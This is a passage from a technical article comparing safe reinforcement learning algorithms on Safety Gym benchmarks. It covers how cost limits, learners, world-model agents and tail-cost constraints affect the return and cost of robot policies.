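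On Ant, most of the lost return comes from having a speed limit at all, and the exact cost limit matters much less. PPO ended with a return of 5,978 at a cost of 958, PPO-Lagrangian with 3,262 at a cost of 12, and another OmniSafe method with 3,053 at a cost of 0.4.

How much of the loss on the navigation tasks belongs to the learner? The parking argument, in which the robot stays still in some episodes, turns each row of such a table into a lower bound on the frontier. For a policy with return $r$ and cost $c$, it gives

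$$V(x) \ge r\,\frac{x}{c} \quad \text{for } x \le c, \qquad V(x) \ge r \quad \text{for } x > c.$$

On PointGoal2, PPO's return of 25.5 at a cost of 159 implies that a return of at least 4.0 is possible at a cost limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian earned 2.0 at a cost of 41, where at least 6.6 was possible. CPO earned 2.5 at almost the same cost, also far below the bound. A single row can't give an upper bound, so it can't show how much of the lost return is due to the task itself.

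Results from OmniSafe's early-termination methods support the same conclusion. These methods end an episode once its cost reaches the allowance, which is why many of their costs are exactly 25.00. TRPO with early termination had a return of 8.6 on PointGoal2, more than four times PPO-Lagrangian's. On CarButton1 its return was 4.3, compared with 0.3 for PPO-Lagrangian. A deployed robot could follow the same rule by switching itself off, but its cost might keep rising if it stopped inside a hazard or a moving obstacle hit it. The comparison is therefore slightly unfair to the other methods, but the gaps are large.

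Dividing returns by PPO's doesn't make the tasks comparable either. In SafePO's results for PointPush1, PPO, which has no cost limit, had a return of 0.82 and a cost of 58, while RCPO, another method with a learned multiplier, had a return of 4.35 and a cost of 23. A limit can't raise the best achievable return, so PPO reached at most 19% of it. PPO's results also depend on the library. In OmniSafe's tests without a cost limit, PPO's return on Swimmer was 113 in OmniSafe's own code, 38 in the Tianshou library and 274 in Stable-Baselines3, which tunes its settings for each task.

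### High-return and cautious methods

OmniSafe's *Case Study*, another page of the documentation, divides algorithms into "radical" and "conservative" ones. It calls PPO-Lagrangian and CPO radical, meaning that they seek high reward and violate the limit more often. It calls P3O (penalised PPO) and PCPO (projection-based constrained policy optimisation) conservative. P3O uses a penalty function instead of a learned multiplier, and PCPO is a relative of CPO that handles reward and cost in separate steps.

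*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), another benchmark library, gives PCPO's update formula, which helps to explain its lower returns. PCPO first takes the step that TRPO would take, ignoring the cost limit. If the predicted cost is too high, it then moves back to the nearest point that meets the limit. In the earlier two-parameter example, TRPO's step was $(0.8, 0.6)$, with a predicted cost of 25.6. Using ordinary distance, the nearest point with a predicted cost of 25 is $(0.5, 0.6)$, which gives a predicted gain in return of 3.8. CPO chose $(0.5, 0.87)$, which has the same predicted cost but a predicted gain of 4.6. After moving back, PCPO has used less than the permitted step length, so it tends to improve more slowly.

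OmniSafe's final results at a limit of 25 fit the two labels poorly. Each cell shows return, with cost in brackets.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID | CPO | PCPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 13.0 (25.8) | 8.4 (25.7) | 20.5 (28.8) | 18.6 (23.0) | 1.6 (31.1) |
| CarGoal1 | 13.3 (21.7) | 10.6 (30.7) | 25.5 (43.3) | 21.6 (38.4) | −1.1 (50.6) |
| PointButton1 | 4.6 (20.8) | 1.2 (29.4) | 4.0 (40.0) | 2.7 (49.4) | −0.3 (52.9) |
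| Ant | 3,262 (12.1) | 3,213 (14.3) | 3,099 (14.1) | 2,257 (10.4) | 2,637 (20.7) |
| Hopper | 962 (14.0) | 1,713 (9.0) | 1,714 (13.4) | 1,551 (15.5) | 1,232 (16.3) |

A cautious method should trade return for lower cost. P3O ended with lower return and higher cost than PPO-Lagrangian on 10 of the 14 tasks. PCPO had a lower return than CPO on 13 tasks but a lower cost on only six. A policy with lower return and higher cost than another is below the frontier, and calling it conservative misdescribes a failure to learn.

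The case study uses different data, which may explain the conflict. It plots episodes from throughout training on four tasks and omits points more than three standard deviations from the mean. P3O's final cost on PointGoal1 has a mean of 31 and a standard deviation of 80. Since cost can't be negative, a few very high-cost episodes must account for much of that average. P3O could look cautious in most episodes and still exceed the limit on average, particularly in a plot that leaves out extreme values.

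The page's other contrast, between fluctuating and stable methods, is better supported. The page describes large swings in PPO-Lagrangian's violations and much smaller extremes with PID control. In the final results for PointGoal1, the two methods have almost the same average cost, but the standard deviation is 35 for PPO-Lagrangian and 8 for the PID version. The PID agent also earned a third less return.

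### PointGoal1 in different code

The same algorithm on the same task gave very different results when different researchers ran it. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) provide another result for comparison in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*. They study how to learn a safety constraint from people's preferences between recorded runs, and use PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost as a reference. Their Goal task uses the Point robot and is probably the level 1 version.

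| Code or study | Cost limit | PPO-Lagrangian's return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePO | 25 | 12.5 | 37.6 |
| OmniSafe | 25 | 13.0 | 25.8 |
| OpenAI's 2019 code, in a test by Ji, Zhang and colleagues | 25 | about 17.4 | about 19 |
| Belouadah and colleagues | 25 | 21.8 | 22.0 |
| Spoor and colleagues | 25 | 22.8 | above 25 |
| Li and colleagues | 20 | 23.5 | 20.7 |

SafePO and OmniSafe report similar returns, but one reports a cost 50% above the limit and the other a cost almost exactly at it. Chance could explain part of this difference. If OmniSafe's average covers ten episodes from each of five seeds, a standard deviation of 35 gives a standard error of about 5, or more if episodes from the same seed resemble each other. Safety-Gymnasium's tables colour every average above 25 as a breach, including PID's 26.3 on this task, but with so few episodes, an average this close to the limit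 is very weak evidence that the expected cost exceeds it.

The differences in return are too large to dismiss in this way. If the task versions match, Li and colleagues' result shows that a return of 23.5 is possible at a cost of 20.7. In that case, OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian agents missed at least 45% of the achievable return, even at a higher cost.

Several differences between the studies could contribute:

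- **Environment version.** The new Point robot moves differently from the 2019 one, and later studies may use different releases of the task.
- **Training length.** Spoor and colleagues trained for 35 million steps and OmniSafe for 10 million. Belouadah and colleagues also trained for 10 million and reached 21.8, so longer training can't be the whole explanation.
- **Network.** SafePO uses two hidden layers of 64 units for the Point robot. Li and colleagues used a deeper network with 256 units per layer.
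- **Multiplier.** SafePO starts it near zero, while Spoor and colleagues started it at 1.0 and rescaled the cost gradient.
- **Measurement.** Belouadah and colleagues reported interquartile means, so their ordinary average cost could be above 22.

None of these studies changes one setting at a time between libraries, so the best clue comes from comparisons within a library. When SafePO switches from PPO to TRPO with the same multiplier settings, the return on PointGoal1 rises from 12.5 to 19.0 and the cost falls from 37.6 to 22.9. The return in OmniSafe rises similarly, from 13.0 to 18.5. OmniSafe's PPO and TRPO agents earned nearly the same return without a limit, 25.4 and 27.2, so most of PPO's disadvantage appears only once cost enters the objective.

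Switching from PPO to TRPO matters even more with PID control. OmniSafe's PID agents earned a return of 8.4 with PPO but 19.2 with TRPO, at a cost of 21.4. On CarGoal1 the return rose from 10.6 to 25.5, also at a slightly lower cost. Belouadah and colleagues also found low navigation returns with PID, but these results suggest that the interaction between PPO and the controller is a likelier cause than PID control itself. PPO and TRPO also differ in settings such as the number of training passes per batch, so the comparison doesn't isolate a single cause. GUARD reduces this problem by building all its safety methods on TRPO, with the same network size and training procedure.

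CPO's results also varied with the code. In the comparison by Ji, Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI's CPO reached 81% of PPO's return on PointGoal1, with a cost twice the limit. SafePO's version reached 78% with a cost 1.1 times the limit. A third library, RL-Safety-Algorithms, reached 28% with a cost twice the limit. At least on this task, much of the excess cost that made CPO look poor in 2019 seems to come from its implementation or settings.

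Ji, Zhang and colleagues summarise each library by dividing its average normalised return by its average normalised cost. For PPO-Lagrangian, SafePO scores 0.64 and OpenAI's code 0.41. This ratio is a poor measure of success under a limit. Reducing the cost from 20 to 10 at the same return would double the score, although both policies satisfy a limit of 25 and are equally good under it. On PointGoal1, OpenAI's code had a higher return and a lower cost than SafePO.

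### Limits chosen task by task

Some researchers now set different limits for different tasks. Li and colleagues used 5 for three speed-limited tasks, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button. They argue that a uniform limit is uninformative, because a loose one hardly constrains the simple tasks and a tight one makes the complex tasks infeasible. They tested this by training every method on all six tasks with a limit of 20. PPO-Lagrangian's results are below, with cost in brackets.

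| Task | Task-specific limit | Return at that limit | Return at a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 (4.8) | 2,803 (20.8) |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 (4.9) | 3,075 (19.5) |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 (5.0) | 6,248 (19.7) |
| Goal | 20 | 23.5 (20.7) | 23.5 (20.7) |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 (36.2) | 1.81 (19.8) |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 (38.3) | 2.62 (18.5) |

The experiment shows that the same cost limit is more demanding on some tasks than on others. Tightening the limit from 20 to 5 reduced return by less than 7% on the speed-limited tasks. Return fell by 62% on Push when the limit went from 35 to 20, and by 71% on Button when it went from 40 to 20.

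PPO-Lagrangian kept 38% of its earlier return on Push and 29% on Button, so Li and colleagues overstate its drop when they describe the returns on these tasks as near zero for all methods. Both tasks were feasible, since its average cost was below 20 on each. Imperfect training also accounts for some of the lost return. On Push, using the policy trained at a limit of 35 in 55% of episodes and staying still in the rest would earn about 2.6 at the same cost, so the agents trained at a limit of 20 missed at least 31% of the achievable return.

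Their claim that a uniform limit makes the methods indistinguishable holds on Push, where three of the four methods ended with returns between 1.77 and 1.90. It doesn't hold on Button, where the same three methods were within 3% of one another at a limit of 40 but had returns of 1.78, 1.97 and 2.62 at a limit of 20.

Testing several limits doesn't guarantee a usable curve either, as the piano and racing benchmarks showed. The racing task also had only one seed for two of its three limits.

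Cost limits that make a benchmark informative may be poor limits for a real system. Li and colleagues raise the limit with the difficulty of the task, so the robot with the hardest task is allowed twice as many collisions as the one with the easiest navigation task. Spoor and colleagues choose limits by the slope of a measured curve. Both are reasonable ways to compare algorithms, but a factory wouldn't let a robot hit people twice as often because its work was harder. It would set the limit by the harm a collision does, and that limit might fall on a part of the curve that benchmark designers avoided because every method did badly there.

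## SafeDreamer: how much of the lost return is due to the learner

When Spoor and colleagues tightened the cost limit on PointGoal1 from 25 to 10, the return of their PPO agents fell from 22.8 to 6.6. The parking results suggested that part of this loss came from the learner, but couldn't show how much. Later agents make the learner's share clearer, because some earn high returns at very low cost on the same task.

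### Two parts of a measured drop

Let $M(d)$ be the return that a learner reaches under a limit $d$, and let $S(d) = V(d) - M(d)$ be its shortfall from the frontier. If $d_1$ is tighter than $d_2$, the measured drop is

$$M(d_2) - M(d_1) = \bigl[V(d_2) - V(d_1)\bigr] + \bigl[S(d_1) - S(d_2)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the return lost to the tighter limit itself, which depends only on the task. The second is how much the learner's shortfall grows. A measured curve gives only their sum. If the shortfall is the same at both limits, the curve has the right slope but is too low.

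A better learner helps separate the return lost to the learner from the return lost to the tighter cost limit. Any earlier result with a lower return than the better learner's and at least the same cost must have been below the frontier. The loss due to the tighter limit is harder to estimate because it also depends on the frontier at the looser limit, where experiments also give only lower bounds.

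For this argument, the reward, cost, robot, episode length and starting layouts must match. Training budgets can differ because the frontier doesn't depend on how long anyone trained, though they matter when asking whether the weaker algorithm would have caught up with more data. Observations need more care because a robot with a rear camera can avoid hazards that a robot with only a front camera never sees. The front-camera robot may therefore be unable to match the other's results, however well it learns.

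### Planning inside a learned model

*Safe DreamerV3* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) added a cost signal to DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment. The version published in 2024 is called SafeDreamer. Model-free algorithms such as PPO-Lagrangian learn only from steps the robot takes. SafeDreamer compresses what the robot has seen into a compact state and learns to predict the next state, reward and cost for any action, so it can also practise on imagined sequences.

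One variant uses the model to plan before every action:

1. The planner samples about 500 sequences of 15 actions and predicts the reward and cost of each.
2. It scales each predicted cost up to a whole episode and compares it with the limit.
3. If enough sequences pass, it ranks those by predicted return. Otherwise it ranks all of them by cost and ignores reward.
4. It samples new sequences around the best ones, six rounds in all, and the robot carries out the first action of the resulting plan.

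These predictions don't include hazards more than 15 actions away, so a second variant adds a multiplier, $\lambda$. It ranks the passing sequences by return minus $\lambda$ times a long-run cost estimate, and a PID rule adjusts $\lambda$ using the costs of real episodes. A third variant uses a multiplier to train an ordinary policy on imagined sequences, and that policy acts without planning.

### Errors in the cost estimate

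Huang and colleagues set the cost limit to 2.0 rather than zero for tasks with camera images because the learned cost model may predict a small positive cost even in a safe state. Over 1,000 steps, a limit of 2.0 allows an average predicted cost of 0.002 per step. If the model wrongly predicts 0.005 per step in empty space, every plan exceeds the limit and the planner no longer uses reward to choose among them. The same error would be harmless at a limit of 25, which allows 0.025 per step.

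A multiplier has a similar problem if it is set from a cost critic, the network that predicts future cost. If the critic underestimates an episode's cost by 5, training settles at a true cost of 30 under a limit of 25, and at 7 under a limit of 2. If the critic overestimates by 5, even a motionless robot appears to break the limit of 2, and the multiplier keeps growing.

Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) ran into this at a limit of 25 in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*. Their agent, Safe SLAC, also infers a compact state from camera images, but it neither plans nor trains on imagined sequences. Bias in its cost critic kept it from learning safe policies, and standard corrections didn't help. They solved the problem by setting the multiplier from the real cost of each training episode.

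PPO-Lagrangian already does this, so a biased critic can't shift its limit, but it can still distort the policy updates, because the critic helps determine which actions are blamed for a collision. Huang and colleagues put more weight on data, attributing the low returns of model-free methods to learning from real samples alone. They also say that rare, unevenly distributed costs make the cost critic hard to train, and that these methods need a lot of training to discover even that staying put avoids all cost.

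There is more direct evidence for algorithms that reuse stored experience. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) compares critics' predictions with recorded costs on five navigation tasks, using a cost limit of 10 and ten seeds. Early in training, the critics underestimated cost and the agents exceeded the limit. Changing how the agents explored made little difference on these tasks, so the paper concludes that underestimation is the main bottleneck when costs are sparse. Some underestimation is expected, because a policy that favours actions with low predicted cost will also favour actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

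Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, deliberately varied the cost estimate used to train their agent, SPOWL, which has several cost critics. Training on the critics' lowest estimate led to dangerous violations, training on the highest made the solutions worse, and training on the average worked best. This is better evidence that biased cost estimates cause violations than a correlation between the two.

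### What SafeDreamer achieved, and with which cameras

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer with camera images on PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointPush1, PointButton1 and CarGoal1. They used five seeds and trained for one million steps on Goal tasks and two million on Push. They lowered the baselines' cost limit from 25 to 2.0 and gave the model-free ones larger networks than usual. SafeDreamer reached nearly zero cost on all five tasks. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, it also matched the return of agents trained without a cost limit. The model-free agents could eventually approach zero cost, but their returns stayed low.

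The SafeDreamer paper plots these results as curves, but reports numbers for two racing tasks. In Car-Racing, where skidding incurs a cost, DreamerV3 had a return of 775 at a cost of 580, and SafeDreamer had a return of 763 at a cost of 0.04. In FormulaOne, DreamerV3 had a return of 32.2 at a cost of 56, and SafeDreamer had a return of 25.3 at a cost of 0.43. Avoiding nearly all cost therefore reduced return by less than 2% in Car-Racing and by 21% in FormulaOne. Both agents build on the same kind of world model, which removes much of the usual difference between learners.

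Both racing results come from the variant that doesn't plan while acting, so planning at every step isn't necessary for near-zero cost. Adding a multiplier to the planner worked poorly in the 2023 version, where its cost estimates were too pessimistic and return didn't converge. The quality of the model seems to matter more. When Huang and colleagues removed camera-image reconstruction from its training, return rose more slowly and cost didn't fall. Giving unsafe steps more weight in the cost model's training helped reduce cost. The trade-off remained on PointGoal1, where lowering the cost limit still tended to lower return.

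Unlike in Safety Gym, Huang and colleagues gave SafeDreamer's robot both front and rear views, and they changed the sensor readings in the non-camera tasks to make them easier to model. The camera change probably matters most on PointPush1, where Safe SLAC stayed safe but earned very little return. Hogewind and colleagues blamed the low return on the box blocking the robot's view while it pushed, a problem that a rear camera reduces. SafeDreamer's success shows that the task allows high return at low cost, but not that Safe SLAC learned badly from what it could see.

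Safe SLAC's other results, from six Safety Gym tasks with three seeds each, show how much the multiplier affects return and cost. On DoggoGoal1, Safe SLAC earned a far higher return than the older algorithms but slightly exceeded the cost limit of 25. Tripling the multiplier's learning rate made the agent safer but lowered its return. On PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, Safe SLAC also earned more than the world-model agent of As and colleagues, partly because it used more of the allowed cost.

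### The same tasks with the same sensors

Latyshev and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving every agent sensor readings and 5 million training steps. Their own agent, SPOWL, extends TD-MPC2, a world-model agent with no cost limit. SPOWL plans only three steps ahead. It looks for plans whose predicted return is at least as high as that of its own policy's suggestions and whose predicted cost is no higher, rather than applying a fixed cost limit. If the chosen action fails a similar comparison, SPOWL takes the policy's action instead. An error that adds the same amount to every cost estimate cancels out in these comparisons, but it could make every plan fail a fixed limit.

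In the table below, each cell shows return, with cost in brackets.

| Task | TD-MPC2, no limit | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lagrangian, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5 (52.3) | 26.9 (1.5) | 12.0 (10.3) | 14.5 (19.7) |
| PointGoal2 | 27.4 (179.0) | 13.7 (4.8) | 5.2 (0) | 2.0 (33.7) |
| PointPush1 | 20.8 (34.2) | 18.7 (1.8) | 12.5 (7.3) | 4.4 (24.2) |
| PointButton1 | 33.4 (103.3) | 10.0 (5.4) | 0.1 (0.3) | 3.7 (33.6) |
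| CarGoal1 | 34.8 (51.2) | 31.3 (1.0) | 6.6 (0) | 18.4 (30.5) |
| DoggoGoal1 | 27.9 (72.6) | 19.0 (0.3) | 1.1 (0) | 0 (21.8) |
| AntGoal1 | 61.0 (70.9) | 38.9 (2.0) | 0.2 (0) | 5.1 (23.6) |

SPOWL beat PPO-Lagrangian on return and cost in every task. The Doggo result also confirms that this robot can walk to its goals at almost no cost.

SafeDreamer did much worse here than in its own paper, even on PointGoal1, where Huang and colleagues reported that it did as well with sensor readings as with images. The modified readings may explain the difference, or Latyshev and colleagues may have tuned SafeDreamer less well than their own agent, SPOWL. Either way, SPOWL's results are stronger evidence about the reward–cost frontier than SafeDreamer's.

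Lowering PPO-Lagrangian's cost limit was no substitute for a better learner. On PointPush1, reducing the limit from 25 to 2 cut return from 4.4 to 1.5 and raised average cost from 24.2 to 33.5. Costs varied widely between runs, but these two results can't both lie on a reward–cost frontier, where a lower return comes with a lower cost.

Most of the drop in return that Spoor and colleagues measured on PointGoal1 is very likely due to the learner rather than the task. The task versions appear to match, since TD-MPC2's return and cost without a limit are close to those of OmniSafe's unconstrained agents. SPOWL's result means that a return of at least 26.9 is possible under a cost limit of 10. For the task to account for even half of the PPO agents' loss of 16.2, some policy would have to earn 35.0 under a limit of 25. This is very unlikely, since it is 27% more than TD-MPC2 earned with no limit.

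Planning explains only part of SPOWL's advantage. Planning alone did well on PointGoal1, but on DoggoGoal1 the policy alone learned faster, and planning caught up only near the end. On PointPush1, combining the two clearly worked better than using either alone.

### Seven learners, seven slopes

A learner can get a flat curve without a world model. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) trained seven model-free agents on PointGoal1 at three cost limits, with 3 million steps and five seeds each. All seven reuse stored experience. Some build on SAC and others on TD3, a related algorithm with a deterministic policy. CVPO computes an improved action distribution that respects the limit, then fits the policy to it.

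The new method, SGPC, tries small changes to each action during training and pulls the policy towards a modified action with a lower predicted violation. It also corrects the cost critic by subtracting the gap between the critic's average prediction and the average cost of recent episodes. Liu and colleagues call this correction a heuristic, because the two averages cover different states and different amounts of remaining time.

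| Learner | Limit 5 | Limit 15 | Limit 25 | Drop in return from 25 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3-Lagrangian | 22.7 (4.1) | 23.9 (15.8) | 23.5 (24.1) | 3% |
| CVPO | 25.8 (7.3) | 26.4 (17.8) | 26.8 (24.9) | 4% |
| TD3 with PID | 22.8 (3.4) | 24.4 (11.5) | 23.9 (23.1) | 5% |
| TD3 with SGPC | 22.1 (3.0) | 22.7 (6.3) | 23.3 (9.6) | 5% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 17.6 (5.1) | 17.5 (11.7) | 20.6 (21.3) | 15% |
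| SAC with SGPC | 18.7 (1.8) | 19.4 (4.1) | 25.6 (12.6) | 27% |
| SAC with PID | 11.4 (2.9) | 15.0 (8.7) | 26.2 (26.5) | 56% |

The drop in return ranged from 3% to 56% across learners, even though the task, limits and training budget were the same. A researcher who had tested only SAC with PID would have concluded that a limit of 5 greatly reduces return.

Some of the steep drops may come from a few failed runs. At a limit of 5, SAC with SGPC had a mean return of 18.7 and a standard deviation of 9.7. If four seeds had returns of about 23.4 and one had a return of zero, the mean would be 18.7 and the standard deviation between seeds would be 9.4. The averages would then reflect how often training fails at a tight limit, and most of the trained robots would have lost little return.

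Much of the gap between these agents and on-policy methods, which learn only from fresh experience, comes from the training budget. Liu and colleagues' CPO agent earned a return of 7.1 on PointGoal1 after 3 million steps, while SAC with SGPC earned 25.6. OmniSafe's CPO earned 20.5 after 10 million steps, but its cost was 28.8.

### The best measured points

On PointGoal1, SPOWL's return of 26.9 at a cost of 1.5 beats all 21 results in the table above on both measures. On CarGoal1, SPOWL earned 31.3 at a cost of 1.0, while Liu and colleagues' SAC agent with PID earned 34.8 at a cost of 23.1. TD-MPC2 earned the same 34.8 with no cost limit, so a limit of 25 seems to barely reduce the return on this task. OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian agents earned 13.3 there at a cost of 21.7.

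The result on PointButton1 is less certain. TD3 with SGPC earned 33.8 at a cost of 8.8, slightly more than TD-MPC2 earned at a cost of 103. This would mean that a tight limit barely reduces return on a task where every earlier curve was steep. However, CPO also did unusually well in the same tests. It earned 12.0 after 3 million steps, compared with 1.3 after 5 million in the tests by Latyshev and colleagues and 4.0 after 10 million in OmniSafe. On PointGoal1, by contrast, the shortest training gave the lowest return. The Button task or its settings may therefore differ between these studies, and someone should run TD3 with SGPC and TD-MPC2 in the same code before anyone revises the frontier to match this result.

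PointGoal2 has the largest unexplained loss of return. SPOWL kept half of TD-MPC2's return on this task, at a cost of 4.8. Using TD-MPC2's policy in 11.6% of episodes and SPOWL's in the rest would earn a return of 15.3 at a cost of 25, far above the bound of 4.0 from parking a PPO agent. SPOWL trains its policy towards a cost close to zero, and Latyshev and colleagues tested no looser setting, so a version trained for a limit of 25 might do even better.

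## PointGoal1's worst episodes: what a limit on average cost leaves out

The costs compared so far are averages over episodes, so a robot can meet a limit of 25 and still have a few episodes with costs far above it. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured how bad these episodes get, using PointGoal1 as their main example.

### The worst tenth of episodes

Suppose a robot's costs over ten episodes are 0, 0, 0, 4, 6, 10, 15, 20, 35 and 150. The mean is 24, which meets a limit of 25. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 0.1 is the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, which here is the single episode with a cost of 150, six times the limit. Another robot with a cost of 24 in every episode would have the same mean but a CVaR of 24. PPO-Lagrangian would change its multiplier by the same amount for both robots, because its update uses only the mean.

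In general,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C) = \frac{1}{0.1}\int_{0.9}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of episodes stays at or below. This tail cost is never lower than the mean. It is also never more than ten times the mean, because the other episodes can't have negative costs.

Limiting the tail cost makes random choice less useful. Under a limit of 25 on average cost, the warehouse robot took the shortcut in one episode in six, so its worst tenth of episodes were all shortcuts and its tail cost was 50. To reduce the tail cost to 25, the robot can take the shortcut in at most one episode in sixty, which lowers its return from 8.33 to 8.03. Parking doesn't help much either. A robot that drives recklessly at a cost of 100 in a quarter of episodes and stays still in the rest has a mean cost of 25 but a tail cost of 100. The earlier lower bounds from parking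 therefore apply only to limits on average cost.

### Five algorithms on PointGoal1

Tetteh and Fleming trained five standard algorithms with a cost limit of 25, for one million steps per run, and tested each final policy on 100 episodes with new layouts. One of the five is FOCOPS, the simpler 2020 alternative to CPO. The table below shows PointGoal1 results averaged over three runs per algorithm, or four for PPO-Lagrangian. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

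| Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Tail cost | Share of all cost in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |

CPO's mean cost of 19 would pass an ordinary benchmark, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139, while the other 90% averaged about 6.

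The other four algorithms are weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title, because they weren't safe on average. Their mean costs were about twice the limit, so their tail costs had to exceed it too. The same is true of every result Tetteh and Fleming report for these algorithms on PointGoal2 and PointButton1 in this first comparison, where tail costs ranged from 246 to 455.

Short training may explain some of the excess, since OmniSafe's agents trained ten times as long. The test procedure may also have contributed, because Tetteh and Fleming had each policy take its average action in every state, and an optimal policy under a cost limit may need to choose actions at random.

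### Stronger and tail-aware constraints

Tetteh and Fleming next tried four kinds of constraint on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, in 38 training runs with one seed per configuration:

- A network predicted whether the robot could still avoid a violation. In some versions, the policy pursued reward only where the prediction was favourable and otherwise tried to reduce the violation.
- The policy received the unused part of its cost allowance as an input, and a penalty replaced the reward once the allowance ran out.
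- The multiplier responded to the tail cost of the ten most recent episodes, or to their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
- A cost critic predicted 32 quantiles of future cost in place of one average, and the policy's penalty depended on the highest ones.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, return fell towards zero, but tail cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. Tetteh and Fleming tested 17 PointGoal1 policies after training, including one trained without a constraint, and none had a tail cost within the limit.

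The task alone can't explain these failures. PointGoal1's hazards don't move, so a robot that starts outside them and stays still gets no reward and has no cost. The trained agents also got almost no reward, but some of their episodes had very high costs. The third method relied on a noisy signal as well, because the worst tenth of ten episodes is a single episode.

### When the tail can be controlled

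Tetteh and Fleming built OQ-SAC, a version of SAC that explores optimistically and penalises the worst quarter of predicted costs, and tested it more widely. It kept tail cost within a limit of 25 on every seed for HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, and on four of five seeds for Walker2d. It failed on all four navigation tasks. On PointPush1, its mean cost was 20 and its tail cost 204, so almost all of the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes.

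On HalfCheetah and Hopper, a version that penalised average predicted cost also met the tail limit on every seed, so tail-awareness wasn't essential to the successes.

Tetteh and Fleming conclude that control of the tail appears when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. On HalfCheetah, all of OQ-SAC's test episodes were within the limit, with a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but only 7% of episodes were safe. The conclusion fits these results well but explains little, because a successful policy will always show this pattern. If the worst tenth of episodes has an average cost of at most 25, at least 90% of episodes must be within the limit.

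They also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one seed and a fixed multiplier. With one, four and eight hazards, return stayed near 27 while tail cost rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. A fixed multiplier allows more harm when a task becomes more dangerous, so the increase doesn't show that the tail became uncontrollable. The run with two hazards shows why counting safe episodes isn't enough. Although 94% of its episodes were within the limit, the tail cost was 116, so the six unsafe episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177.

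Results from other agents suggest that the tail on PointGoal1 is controllable. SPOWL, the planning agent tested by Latyshev and colleagues, earned a return of 26.9 there at a mean cost of 1.5. Tail cost is at most ten times the mean, so SPOWL's tail cost averaged no more than 15 across runs. On PointPush1, the same bound gives a tail cost of at most 18, with a return of 18.7. If the task versions match, an agent can combine high return with a safe tail on both tasks, and the failures there are due to the learning algorithms. The bound doesn't show whether this is also possible on PointGoal2 or PointButton1, where SPOWL's mean costs of about 5 allow tail costs of up to about 50.

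### Limiting the mean plus a multiple of the spread

One remedy is to limit how often an episode exceeds the cost limit. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, do this with a nineteenth-century style of probability bound that needs only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of episode cost. Cantelli's inequality states that, for any $k > 0$,

$$\Pr(C - \mu \ge k) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + k^2}.$$

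Setting $k = d - \mu$ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\mu + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1}\;\sigma \le d.$$

If at most 2% of episodes may exceed the limit, the multiple is $\sqrt{49} = 7$, so a robot with a mean cost of 4 under a limit of 25 can have a standard deviation of at most 3. If 10% may exceed it, the multiple is 3. The ten invented episodes have a standard deviation of about 43, so the limit would have to be 154. This is slightly above their CVaR of 150 because the formula gives the highest CVaR possible for that mean and standard deviation.

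The algorithm, Canary, extends CPO with this constraint. To estimate the spread, it needs the average of the squared episode cost. If the running total is $y$, a further cost of $c$ raises its square by $c^2 + 2yc$. A collision with a cost of 1 therefore adds 1 to the square at the start of an episode but 41 when the total is 20. Canary includes the running total in the policy's input so that the policy can take fewer risks as costs add up.

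Counting the episodes that exceed the limit would be more direct but noisy. In a batch of 1,000 episodes with 2% over the limit, only 20 contribute to the estimate, while every episode with a nonzero cost contributes to the mean and standard deviation.

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on their own version of PointGoal with a cost limit of 100, a 2% allowance and 30 seeds. The results cover the second half of training.

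| Method | Quantity it limits | Episodes over the limit | Seeds within the 2% allowance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | none | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| CPO | share of episodes over the limit | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| CPPO | CVaR | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| Canary | mean plus 7 standard deviations | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |

Canary had the fewest violations but earned only a third of CPO's return and 6% of PPO's. It was more reliable across seeds than CVaR-CPO on the other two tasks, but not on this one. Mixing CPO's policy with parking is a useful comparison because the mixture's share of episodes over the limit, unlike its tail cost, is the weighted average of the two policies' shares. If a parked robot has no cost, using CPO's policy in one episode out of three and parking in the rest would also earn 4.0, with 2% of episodes over the limit.

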